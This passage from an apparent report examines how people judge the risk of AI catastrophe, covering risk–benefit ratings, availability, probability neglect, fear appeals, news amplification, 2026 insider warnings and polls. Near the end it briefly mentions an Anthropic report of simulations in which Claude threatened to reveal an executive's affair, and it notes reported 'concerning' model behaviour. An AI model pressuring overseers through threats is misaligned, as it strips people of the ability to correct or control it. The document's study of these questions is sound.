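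The inverse link between perceived risk and benefit was stronger under time pressure, but the size of the difference depends on the calculation. If everyone's ratings are averaged for each of the 23 items and the items are then compared, the correlation is −0.80 with time pressure and −0.75 without it, only a small difference. Comparing different people's ratings of the same item is a more direct test, because it shows whether people who see more benefit in mobile phones, for example, also see less risk in them. By this method, the average correlation was −0.37 with time pressure and −0.12 without it. For alcohol, the correlation went from roughly zero without time pressure to −0.71 with it. For nuclear power, it went from −0.07 to −0.30, a difference that could be chance in so small a sample. The hurried students may have relied on feelings or on another quick rule, such as a general belief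 that good things are safe.

The other experiment gave people information about either risks or benefits and measured how their ratings of the other changed. More than 200 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They then read a short text about each and rated them again. Depending on the group, the texts all described high risk, low risk, high benefit or low benefit. The text on the high benefits of nuclear power, for instance, said that it reduces dependence on imported oil and can supply almost unlimited electricity, but did not mention safety.

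If people judge risk and benefit separately, news about oil imports should not change their estimate of the danger. If both judgements come from one overall feeling, praise for the benefits should make the technology seem safer. The ratings often moved as the affect heuristic predicts. After reading that nuclear power's risks were low, students lowered its average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 and raised its benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, though they had read nothing new about benefits. But only half of the texts changed the rating they were meant to change. In those cases, the other rating moved as predicted 45 percent of the time, stayed the same 31 percent of the time and moved the opposite way 23 percent of the time.

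*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated this experiment with the same texts and 1,552 participants from the United States and Britain, and found the same pattern with one exception.

| Text described | Rating it did not mention | Predicted change | Average change on the ten-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit | Down | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit | Up | +0.74 |
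| High benefit | Risk | Down | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk | Up | −0.14 |

Participants who read that a technology had few benefits rated its benefits much lower, but they did not think it any riskier. Two of the three low-benefit texts had also failed to raise perceived risk in the original experiment. Efendic and colleagues suggest that news of low benefits may be too dull to change people's feelings. Or people may know that a dangerous technology is rarely allowed if it has little use, in which case they reason about the real world more than the affect heuristic implies.

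The replication is strong evidence that information about a technology's risks changes judgements of its benefits, and vice versa. But as Efendic and colleagues state, neither they nor Finucane's group showed that feelings cause these changes. Participants might take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good", and so answer both questions with their overall opinion of the technology. They might also be making reasonable inferences. For example, a reader who learns that nuclear plants already supply a substantial share of the country's electricity could infer that the plants have run for years without killing many people. Efendic and colleagues also mention newer work in which people's risk judgements were influenced more by examples they had just recalled than by their feelings.

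If the finding holds for AI, a report about a new drug designed by AI could make extinction seem less likely to readers, although the drug has no bearing on whether developers can control a superhuman system. A report about AI's dangers could likewise make AI seem less useful. This is an extrapolation from gas, preservatives and nuclear power. AI differs from them because its expected capability is the reason given for fearing catastrophe, so a reader who accepts that reasoning may see an impressive new benefit as a reason to worry.

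### How people rate AI

Studies that ask directly about AI have also found the inverse link. Gabbiadini, Durante and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Eyes of Society*, surveyed 291 people online, most of them young and many from Poland, Portugal, Italy and Britain. Three questions measured how risky they thought AI was, including to privacy and society, and three measured its value to society. The correlation between risk and value was −0.31, about as strong as the link Finucane and colleagues found for a typical item under time pressure. But the two ratings shared only about a tenth of their variation, so plenty of people must have thought AI both valuable and risky, or neither. On average, respondents rated its value at 3.93 out of 5 and its risk at 3.01.

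In their main study, Gabbiadini and colleagues asked about specific applications and were surprised that participants saw medical uses, such as assisted surgery, as the riskiest. Severity is a better explanation than affect, because a mistake in an operation can kill the patient. Affect is not an obvious explanation, since surgery has little in common with the evil machines of film.

A larger German survey seems to show a much tighter connection. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) had 1,100 people each rate 15 of 71 statements about what AI might do or cause in the next decade, ranging from raising living standards to considering humans a threat. Participants rated each statement for likelihood, personal risk, benefit and how positive or negative the prospect was. Risk and benefit together explained 96.4 percent of the variation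 in how positive the statements seemed. Benefit had somewhat more weight (0.71, against −0.50 for risk, where 1 would mean that the rating moved in step with positivity).

The 96.4 percent applies to statements, not to people. Each statement's score is an average over about 230 participants, and averaging removes most of their personal disagreements. This made a large difference for Finucane's students, whose unhurried answers gave a correlation of −0.75 between averages but −0.12 between individuals. The German result is also less surprising than it sounds, because calling something useful and safe is very close to calling it positive. The survey does establish that Germans judge possible uses of AI one by one, and that they see many of the uses they expect as risky and of little benefit.

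*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared the responses of 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public to the 71 statements. The experts thought the developments described were more likely, less risky, more beneficial and more positive overall than the public did. They also gave risk less weight relative to benefit in their overall judgment. The two groups gave similar answers about medical diagnosis and criminal use of AI, but differed over whether AI should decide legal cases or make political decisions.

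The affect heuristic would predict this difference if AI researchers like AI more than other people do. The difference could equally arise because researchers know more about AI, and the survey cannot separate the two explanations. People who dislike a technology seldom make it their career, so the experts' feelings deserve the same suspicion as the public's. It seems unlikely that the public saw more risk because it expected AI to do more, since its estimates of likelihood were lower than the experts'.

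None of these studies shows that the affect heuristic raises or lowers estimates of extinction risk. Their questions were mostly about privacy, work, medicine and government, and Hoes and Gilardi found that opinions about such immediate harms form a separate group from opinions about extinction. YouGov's 2023 poll also provides some evidence that the inverse link does not simply extend to extinction. Frequent users of AI tools presumably find them useful, so the link implies that they should worry less, but they were much more concerned than non-users about AI ending humanity. Use is an imperfect sign of liking, and a study that measured liking and extinction estimates in the same people would be more informative than either finding.

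### When the odds stop mattering

Feelings may also change how people respond to a probability they already know. Someone who vividly imagines a disaster pictures the same event whether its chance is one in ten or one in a thousand. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "probability neglect" for reacting to how bad an outcome is with little regard for how likely it is.

The psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee published the best-known demonstration in 2001. They asked some people to imagine an experiment with either a 1 percent or a 99 percent chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and to say how much they would pay to avoid the shock. Others answered the same question about losing $20, at the same odds.

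| Possible loss | Median payment to avoid a 1% chance | Median payment to avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $20 in cash | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

As the chance of the bad outcome went from 1 to 99 percent, payments to avoid the cash loss rose eighteenfold, while payments to avoid the shock rose by less than half. By simple proportion, a person willing to pay $10 to avoid an almost certain shock should pay about ten cents to avoid a 1 percent chance of one, but the median payment was 70 times that. Rottenstreich and Hsee proposed that a shock arouses feeling and a small sum of money does not, and that feelings respond mainly to whether a bad thing is possible.

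A less emotional explanation is that people can easily multiply a sum of money by its probability. A 1 percent chance of losing $20 costs 20 cents on average, but a shock has no price to start from, so people may have named a modest sum whether the shock was likely or unlikely. Because the shock and the cash differ in both emotional impact and ease of calculation, it is hard to tell how much of the result is due to feeling. The payments were also hypothetical.

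The table also shows that probability neglect can lead to too little fear. People would pay more to avoid a 1 percent chance of the shock than a 1 percent chance of the cash loss, but at 99 percent they would pay less. People who react only to the picture of an outcome can be too frightened of a remote danger and too relaxed about a probable one. An outcome that produces no vivid picture, as may be the case with "permanent disempowerment", could leave them unmoved at any odds.

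For AI, all this is inference. If it holds, public worry should hardly change if experts revised their estimate of extinction from 10 percent to 1 percent, or the other way. Researchers could test this directly by giving different groups different expert estimates and comparing how much they worried and what they would give up to reduce the danger. The German finding that expected likelihood had no relation to how positive a statement seemed does not test this, because Brauner and colleagues asked how good or bad each prospect was, and a terrible event is equally terrible whether or not anyone expects it.

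A strong reaction to a small chance of extinction also does not prove that people are neglecting probability. Paying $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance of a shock looks excessive because the same population would pay only about $10 to avoid the shock itself. Extinction is so much worse that a great deal of worry at 1 percent may be proportionate. People would be neglecting probability if they worried just as much at one in a million.

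### Fear and anger

The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner showed in 2000 and 2001 that an emotion's effect on perceived risk depends on more than whether it is pleasant. Fearful people gave pessimistic estimates of risk, while angry people gave optimistic ones, much like those of happy people. This held for people who were fearful or angry by temperament. It also held when the researchers induced the emotion, which makes it unlikely that some other trait of anxious or irritable people was responsible.

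Lerner and Keltner attributed the difference to how frightened and angry people see their situation. A frightened person feels uncertain about what will happen and unable to control it. An angry person feels sure about what happened and who is to blame, and believes something can be done. These impressions carry over to other judgements, so someone angry with a neighbour may think a heart attack less likely.

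With two other colleagues, Lerner and Fischhoff then tested the effect on a real public danger. In the weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, they prompted some members of a national sample of 973 Americans to focus on their anger about the attacks and others to focus on their fear. The anger group gave lower estimates of the risk from terrorism than the fear group. Of these experiments, this one is the closest parallel to AI because the emotion and the risk estimate concerned the same threat.

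Public feeling about AI probably contains both fear and anger. People are likely to fear a machine that nobody can understand or stop, and to be angry at a company that risks other people's lives for profit. Most of Quinnipiac's respondents distrusted the industry's leaders. If Lerner and Keltner's result carries over, a news story that blames a particular executive could make readers keener on regulation while lowering their estimate of the danger, and a story about a system escaping all control could raise that estimate. Nobody can infer these effects from the usual polls, because a respondent who is furious with the industry and one who is frightened of AI can both answer "very concerned".

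## Vividness, news coverage and film

People also judge how likely or common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a mental shortcut called the availability heuristic. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologists who named it in 1973, later gave the example of a person who estimates the risk of heart attack in middle age by thinking of acquaintances who have had one. This is often sensible, since common events usually leave more memories than rare ones. It misleads people when examples are easy to recall for some other reason, such as heavy news coverage or a memorable film.

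### Causes of death

In 1978 Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and three colleagues published the best-known study of this shortcut in risk research. They asked people which of two causes killed more Americans, or how many people a given cause killed in a year. People got the broad order right, but they overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. Most thought accidents killed more people than strokes, when strokes killed nearly twice as many. Most also thought tornadoes were deadlier than asthma, which killed about twenty times as many.

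Two things predicted most of the answers: whether a close friend or relative had died of the cause, and how often the person had heard about such deaths in the media. Slovic and Barbara Combs then counted articles in two American newspapers and found about three times as many on homicide as on disease, although disease killed about a hundred times as many people. This coverage may have distorted readers' sense of danger, but dread could also explain the high estimates, because the causes of death that newspapers report most are often the ones people dread most.

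In *How Do People Judge Risks* (2012), Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann tried to separate these influences. They gave 85 students in Basel the 41 causes of death from the 1978 study. Some students judged which cause in each pair killed more people in Switzerland. All of them reported how many people they knew who had died of each cause, how many such deaths they could recall from news, films and novels, and how much dread the cause aroused. The researchers could then check whether a student's choices followed personal cases, personal and media cases combined, or dread.

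Among the choices for which every rule gave an answer, personal cases predicted 81.5 percent and dread predicted 76.7 percent. The gap was wider in a study of 33 students and 24 types of cancer, where personal cases predicted 74 percent of the choices and dread predicted 54 percent, barely better than chance. Adding media cases to the personal ones made the predictions much worse. When the students estimated death tolls as numbers, media cases had no detectable influence beyond that of personal cases and dread.

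| Cause of death | Actual deaths a year in Switzerland | Median estimate | Average cases recalled among people known | Average cases recalled from media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 0 | 15 | 0.02 | 126 |
| Tornado | 1.3 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Homicide | 67 | 50 | 0.20 | 80 |
| Asthma | 145 | 50 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Suicide | 1,334 | 300 | 1.27 | 6 |
| Heart disease | 24,095 | 1,000 | 1.78 | 2.6 |

The students recalled far more deaths from floods than from any other cause in the table, presumably because they counted victims of disasters abroad, but they did not think floods killed many people in Switzerland. Homicide fits the older view better. It killed fewer than half as many people as asthma, but the students gave the same estimate for both, and they recalled many murders from the media and no deaths from asthma.

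The wording of the question mattered here too. When students judged which cause was the "higher risk", or how much the government should spend to save one person from a given cause, dread predicted their answers about as well as personal cases did. Polls on AI catastrophe usually ask about risk or concern, so feelings may influence the answers more than they would influence estimates of death tolls.

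Pachur and colleagues studied students, most of them women, and recorded what they remembered without trying to change it. Someone who already thinks a disease is common may also search their memory harder for cases. Emir Efendić addressed part of this problem in a 2021 paper in the journal *Risk Analysis* by having people recall examples before they judged a risk, and the examples still influenced their judgments more than their feelings did.

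### An event with no past cases

Nobody knows someone who died in an AI takeover, so people can't draw on personal cases, the best predictor in the Swiss study. The students often lacked them too. Personal cases favoured one cause of death over the other in only 29 percent of the pairs, and in most of the rest the student knew of no deaths from either. About a third of the students seem to have considered personal cases first and relied on dread when those didn't decide the matter, and about another third seem to have combined the two. If people judge extinction in the same way, most of them will rely on dread.

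The Swiss finding about the media may not carry over to AI. The students could ignore the floods they had seen on television because they knew something about floods in Switzerland, but few people have such knowledge of superhuman AI. Lauriola, Di Cicco and Savadori (2024), in *Apocalypse now or later?*, similarly argue that most people have no memory of nuclear weapons being used, so they have to rely more on what journalists and film-makers show them about nuclear war.

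People can also imagine an example when they cannot remember one. In 1985 Steven Sherman and colleagues told students about an invented disease and asked some of them to imagine catching it. Compared with students who had only read about the disease, those who imagined it rated their chance of catching it higher when the symptoms were easy to picture, such as headaches and low energy, and lower when the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver.

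That second result matters for AI because a robot with a gun is much easier to picture than permanent disempowerment or a system that pursues a goal nobody intended. If Sherman's result applies, a person who tries and fails to picture the version of the catastrophe that specialists take most seriously may then think it less likely than before.

The availability heuristic can make people complacent about risks they have never experienced. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a 2008 essay that people underestimate the risk of extinction partly because nobody has ever lived through one. He compared them to the many people in flood-prone areas who refuse to buy flood insurance because they cannot conceive of a flood worse than those they remember. But the absence of past extinctions is also evidence that extinction is unlikely. Someone who finds AI extinction hard to believe because predicted apocalypses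 have never happened is not just failing to recall an example, although that record is weak evidence about a technology that did not exist before.

Everyday experience with AI might be another substitute, since a daily chatbot user can recall hundreds of harmless conversations. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that heavy users worried less about AI in Chapman University's latest survey of American fears. YouGov found the opposite in 2023 when it asked about AI ending humanity. The surveys covered different fears, and both the technology and its users changed in the three years between them, so it is unclear whether familiarity reassures people.

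### What films do

The AI scholars whom Chubb and colleagues interviewed blamed science fiction, among other things, for distorting the public conversation. There is little direct evidence on this. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter reported in 2018 that Americans who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. But opposing a weapon is different from expecting extinction, and people who choose to watch such films may already have differed from other people.

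Researchers have better evidence on another disaster film, *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), in which climate change freezes much of the northern hemisphere within days. Thomas Lowe and colleagues questioned British cinema-goers before and after they watched it. The film made them more concerned about climate change but less likely to believe it would cause extreme events. Perhaps the film exaggerated so much that viewers began to associate such disasters with fiction.

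A film about AI could have the same mixed effect. It could make catastrophe easier to picture and more worrying, but also give people a reason to dismiss it as something out of a film. Pollsters would find that the film had spread alarm if they asked only about concern, but might conclude that it had reassured people if they asked only how likely catastrophe was.

Pachur and colleagues cite research by Lennart Sjöberg and Elisabeth Engelberg, who found that films, and news that repeats what people already know, have at best a small and short-lived influence on perceived risk. But critics of science fiction are concerned about the effect of decades of similar stories, and a single viewing is a poor test of that. Almost everyone in rich countries has grown up with such stories, so researchers would struggle to find a comparison group.

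### How alarming news spreads

News organisations compete for readers, and readers prefer bad news. Claire Robertson and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 with records from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same story on different visitors to see which drew more clicks. Because the story stayed the same, any difference in clicks had to come from the headline. Across about 105,000 headlines, each extra negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3 percent.

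That is a small gain, but an editor who picks the better-performing headline every day will end up with a lot of negative ones. Among negative words, those expressing sadness attracted clicks, while those expressing fear slightly discouraged them. Upworthy's readers in the mid-2010s came to the site for uplifting stories, so their tastes may have been unusual.

Coverage of AI can be mostly positive even if people prefer bad news. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz studied thirty years of *New York Times* articles and found more optimism than pessimism about AI throughout, although worries about losing control of it grew in the later years. Their data end in 2016, long before chatbots became widely used or people resigned over extinction risk. Even when most stories are cheerful, readers may remember only the few frightening ones.

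Vivid names can have a similar effect. Lauriola and colleagues describe research on the French crisis over BSE, a fatal cattle disease that can spread to people. French consumers ate less beef after news articles called the disease "mad cow", but not after articles used its medical name. The terms "AI takeover" and "loss of control" may differ in the same way.

In 1988 Roger Kasperson, Slovic and several colleagues proposed a theory called the social amplification of risk, which describes how concern about a danger grows as people pass on news of it. The process starts with an event, such as an accident or a scientist's warning. Journalists, officials, campaigners and friends then each select part of the story, interpret it and pass it on. The public may react by avoiding a product or demanding a law. These reactions have further effects, such as a fall in share prices or a loss of trust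 in an industry, which also become news. In this way, a minor accident at a nuclear plant can harm the nuclear industry more than it harmed anyone's health.

The process can also work in reverse. If journalists find a danger dull, they don't cover it, and people worry about it less than they should. Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses and causes lung cancer, is a common example. Calling a reaction "amplified", however, requires knowing how large the danger is. Safety engineers had at least rough figures for nuclear accidents, but nobody has an agreed figure for the risk of human extinction from AI, so coverage could be exaggerating the danger or understating it.

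Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999) added an account of how people influence each other's beliefs about risk. Suppose a few people say publicly that a danger is serious. Others who know little about it take this as evidence and agree, which gives the next people more apparent evidence. Some who have doubts keep quiet, or even agree aloud, because they don't want to seem callous. The talk makes the danger easier to recall and so more believable, which leads to more talk. Kuran and Sunstein thought this process had made the public more alarmed about Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside a chemical dump, than the evidence justified.

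A cascade can still end in a true belief, because copying other people is reasonable when they know more than you do. Their agreement is stronger evidence when more of them reached their view independently. If twenty people repeat a single post, their agreement reflects only one person's judgement. Social pressure can also hide alarm. People in an industry may privately fear a disaster but stay quiet because they worry that they will look foolish or lose their jobs. When one of them speaks, many others who already shared the fear may speak too.

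### Nuclear fear in Italy, 2022

The closest parallel to a wave of AI warnings may be the months after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, when people across Europe had new reason to think about a catastrophe that almost none of them had experienced. Lauriola and colleagues collected headlines about the war from 22 Italian news outlets during two weeks in each of March, May and July. At the end of each period, they surveyed a panel of 397 Italians, whose average age was 28. They asked separately how much participants feared a nuclear world war and how probable they thought it was.

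The number of headlines fell from 921 in the first period to 355 in May and 127 in July. Words associated with fear became about half as common between March and May, then hardly changed. The panel's fear also dropped sharply between March and May and then more slowly, while its estimates of the probability of nuclear war declined steadily. Lauriola and colleagues suggest that the tone of the news affected people's fear, and that the amount of news affected how probable they thought nuclear war was.

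The study is weak evidence for that explanation, although the explanation fits both the affect heuristic and the availability heuristic. Three points in time cannot establish that two trends are connected, since almost anything that declined that spring would match. The period in which a headline appeared also accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation in fear words between headlines. And Lauriola and colleagues compared the press as a whole with the panel as a whole, so they could not show that the people who read the most frightening headlines were the most afraid.

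The danger itself may also have receded. Russian and Western officials made their most intense nuclear threats in February and March, and by July the threats had lost most of their force. Italians who knew what the governments were saying would have had reason to lower their estimates, regardless of what the newspapers printed. Journalists were reporting on the same change, so the press and the public may both have been following events.

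The Italian panel found the thought of nuclear war nearly as unpleasant in July as in March, but their active worry and their estimates of its probability fell more as it left the news. This is a problem for the simplest version of the affect heuristic, in which people judge how probable a danger is by how unpleasant they find the thought of it.

### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He said neither company was acting responsibly. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that executives and senior researchers speak more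 moderately to the press but express fear in private.

Other employees of AI companies soon joined in. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (*Scientific American*, 2026), Hall reported that a colleague of Coxon's who still worked at Anthropic agreed with him. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), on the blog SmarterArticles, identifies this colleague as Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team working on alignment, the effort to give AI the goals its makers intend. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

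X had counted 24.1 million views of Coxon's post by 10 September. A view can be a glance while scrolling, and one person can account for several, so certainly fewer people took in the message. Newspapers and cable television also covered the story. The National's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026), a Bloomberg report, described the resignation as the latest in a series of increasingly dire warnings from inside the industry. Coxon said on American television that the development of AI did not look very different from *Terminator* or other science fiction films, according to CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026).

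Much of this matches the theory of social amplification. Thousands of people leave technology companies every year, but Coxon's resignation spread because he gave an unusually alarming reason for it, colleagues confirmed that they shared his fear, and journalists put the word "kill" in their headlines. The comparison with *Terminator* gave the audience a familiar picture. Polls then found widespread concern, and Anadolu Agency and others reported the results, so people with no opinion learned that most of their fellow citizens were worried.

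It is less clear that this was an availability cascade in which people copied each other. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026), which summarises a CNN report, notes that a few hours before Coxon resigned, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, had publicly wondered whether things were moving too fast. Clark was therefore not reacting to Coxon, although Clark was less sure than Coxon and was talking about speed. Coxon's remark about private fears suggests that many of the researchers who later spoke up already held their views. They could still have influenced one another in private for years, since they work for a handful of companies and talk to the same people.

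Many polls followed, but most cannot show whether the warnings changed anyone's mind. Politico's poll began five days after the resignation, and its figure of 63 percent is sometimes compared with a Yahoo News/YouGov poll from October 2025, in which, according to SmarterArticles, 53 percent thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. Politico asked how great the risk was, not how likely the outcome was, so the ten-point difference may have nothing to do with the events of September. The older poll does show that a majority of Americans agreed with a statement of this kind nearly a year before Coxon resigned.

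Our World in Data has pointed out that few pollsters have asked the same question about AI for long enough to show a trend, but the following series allow a comparison over time.

| Question | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos: is AI having a negative impact on society? | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (poll ended 20 September 2026) |
| YouGov: concerned about AI ending humanity, liberals | 42% (2023) | 61% (September 2026) |
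| YouGov: concerned about AI ending humanity, conservatives | 45% (2023) | 44% (September 2026) |
| Pew: more concerned than excited about AI | 37% (2021) | 52% (mid-2026) |

Only the Reuters/Ipsos question has results from both shortly before and shortly after the warnings. The later result was three points higher, a difference that would be distinguishable from sampling error only if each poll had about 2,000 respondents or more. The question also did not ask about extinction. The warnings may have greatly increased belief in an AI catastrophe, but the available polls do not show it.

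YouGov's question is about the right subject, but in the three years between its two polls, AI became far more capable and many more people started using it. Conservatives' level of concern barely changed over the same period, which is hard to explain if exposure to news coverage alone raises concern. They may have seen different coverage, or something else may have cancelled its effect.

Concern about AI had been growing well before September. YouGov reported in mid-2025 that Americans were increasingly likely to expect AI to harm society, and in March 2026 a Quinnipiac University poll found that views of AI were souring. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) described the long rise in Pew's figures three weeks before Coxon resigned. In the Chapman survey, fears about AI were among the ten most common for the first time. The survey was published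 on 20 October, but the researchers had collected the answers in the spring.

If the warnings did raise concern, people may have been responding to evidence as much as to vivid coverage. PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns* (2026) reports that on 17 September OpenAI announced it had found six new instances of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour by its models. Hall's article quotes security experts who thought the incidents already on record justified tighter oversight but not panic. Someone who became more worried after following such incidents was learning something about how AI models behave, even if the incidents were far less serious than extinction.

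The researchers' testimony was also evidence. Someone who cannot check a technical claim can reasonably take it more seriously when the people building the technology say it frightens them, particularly when one of them has given up a job over it. A person who thought the chance of catastrophe was negligible and then heard a specialist put it above 10 percent could raise their own estimate without relying on a psychological shortcut. But specialists disagree, and the ones who resign make the news. A reader who heard from Coxon but not from the many researchers who see little danger would have had a skewed sample, and few would have known how to correct for it.

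The two explanations lead to different predictions. If concern rose because people had the subject in mind, it should fall when the coverage does, as fear of nuclear war did in Italy within two months. If people learned from the testimony, their estimates should stay higher even after they stop thinking about Coxon. Pollsters could check this by repeating Politico's question, word for word, after a period of little coverage. A stronger test would be to ask the same people again and record what they remember of the warnings. If availability explains the rise, those who have forgotten the warnings should have returned to their old estimates.

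## Experiments with frightening messages about AI

An experiment can show whether a warning changes people's minds, which the polls of September 2026 could not. If researchers decide at random who reads a warning, only the warning or chance can explain a later difference between readers and non-readers. A few teams have run experiments with messages about AI catastrophe, and psychologists have run hundreds with messages about smoking, driving and disease.

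### Threat and efficacy

A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade by describing a threat. In *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992), the communication scholar Kim Witte proposed an influential theory of how such messages work. Witte then applied the theory to environmental and technological dangers in *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995).

In Witte's model, a person who receives a warning first judges how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or unlikely, they give it no further attention. Witte explains the American public's indifference to radon this way. Home tests were simple and cheap, but people underestimated the harm the gas does and believed their own houses had less of it than average.

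If the threat seems serious, the person then judges efficacy, which is whether the proposed response would work and whether they could carry it out. This judgment determines whether they try to control the danger or only their fear. Someone who fears skin cancer and trusts sunscreen will try to control the danger by using it. Someone who thinks it is too late for sunscreen can control only the fear, perhaps by avoiding the subject, denying the risk, or deciding that the people behind the warning are manipulating them. In both cases, the more serious the threat seems, the more strongly the person reacts.

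Witte's "critical point" is where threat begins to outweigh efficacy. A more frightening message is more persuasive up to that point, but beyond it, more fear makes people stop trying to deal with the danger. People who see no workable response reach the critical point immediately.

On this account, AI catastrophe is a poor subject for a fear appeal. Witte compared the model with Slovic's two dimensions of risk and suggested that people see dreaded, poorly understood technologies, such as nuclear reactors, as serious threats they can do little about. People presumably see an AI takeover the same way. A worried reader can vote, write to a politician or join a campaign, but cannot easily tell whether any of this will help.

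Witte also cites a poll from France after the Chernobyl disaster, when European governments were assuring people that their own reactors were safe. Among people living near two nuclear power stations, only 11 percent wanted information about the risk of an accident. Forty percent wanted to know how the public would be protected if one happened, and 43 percent wanted to know about preventing accidents and about the effects of radiation.

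The model fits personal health risks better than collective dangers. Witte classed angry protests by people who live near a reactor as a way of controlling fear. But when only governments and companies can reduce a danger, protest may be one of the few ways an ordinary person can help control it. The model is also hard to refute, because threat and efficacy have no common unit. A researcher who cannot say in advance where the critical point lies can say afterward that a successful message stayed below it and a failed one went beyond it.

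### Evidence from other dangers

Its main predictions can still be tested across many experiments. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 participants. Each study compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a less frightening one or none, and measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

The average effect was 0.29 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who received the more frightening message would be closer to its recommendation about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the message had no effect. This effect is modest, but it could matter in a campaign that reaches millions of people.

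Messages that included a statement about efficacy had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for those without one. This supports Witte's view that efficacy matters, but not the stronger prediction that a threat without a remedy will backfire. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of message or audience for which the average effect was reliably negative. Very frightening messages did about as well as moderately frightening ones, but the estimated difference of −0.05 came from only 21 samples and was too uncertain to exclude a moderate effect in either direction.

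Results differed widely between studies. In a 1966 experiment by Leventhal and Watts, smokers moved strongly away from the recommended behaviour, with an effect of −1.57. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a decades-long dispute in which sceptics such as Gerjo Kok and colleagues argue that fear appeals work only in rare cases and otherwise make people defensive.

These averages are a weak guide to the effects of messages about AI. At least 202 of the 248 samples received messages about health, where the recommended response was usually something a person could do alone. Messages also worked better when they recommended a one-time action such as vaccination (0.43) than a repeated one such as exercise (0.21). A warning about AI often recommends no action and may be meant only to be believed.

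### Do warnings of extinction distract from immediate harms?

In a 2023 editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", the journal *Nature* complained that talk of extinction draws attention away from immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi call this claim the distraction hypothesis, and their three experiments in 2024 are the most direct test of it.

The first experiment, in February, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening passages in the style of the *New York Times* to keep differences in style from affecting the results. The table gives the effects of reading the five headlines about existential threats.

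| Question | Scale | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is AI capable of causing existential risks? | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (first) | +0.25 |
| Is AI capable of causing immediate harms? | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
| How likely are immediate harms within ten years? | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
| How great would the impact of immediate harms be? | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

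Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so they also applied a stricter test that corrects for this. The only effect that passed the stricter test in both experiments was on ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risks. It was small, about 7 percent of the scale's width in the first experiment. In the third experiment, participants also answered the question on a ten-point scale, and the increase of 0.31 points did not pass the stricter test.

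The best evidence for distraction is the fall of 0.42 in the judged impact of immediate harms, which narrowly missed the stricter threshold. The third experiment did not reproduce it, although it had more participants and each rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. In the first experiment, the headlines about extinction also made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harms, which is the opposite of distraction. The affect heuristic could explain this if the headlines made people feel worse about AI in general. Or readers may have reasoned that a machine able to end humanity could surely spread misinformation.

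These results make it unlikely that a few alarming headlines cause people to dismiss immediate harms. But the distraction hypothesis is also about limited attention, which rating scales don't capture because a participant can give every danger the highest score. Newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time, so extinction could crowd out other subjects in both without changing how serious any individual thinks those subjects are.

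Participants in every group thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, but they rated the impact of the two as similar if they occurred. Few people can really believe that biased software would be about as bad as the end of humanity, so participants probably used the upper part of the scale for anything very bad. That left little room to rate one outcome as far worse than another.

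### What alarming articles change

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had people read seven or eight pages. They mainly studied language that describes AI in human terms, but they also gave one group a "doomsday" packet to check whether a single reading session could change opinions at all. The packet contained extracts from an overview of catastrophic risks by the Center for AI Safety, a *New York Times* article about Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and an Anthropic report on simulations in which its model Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair.

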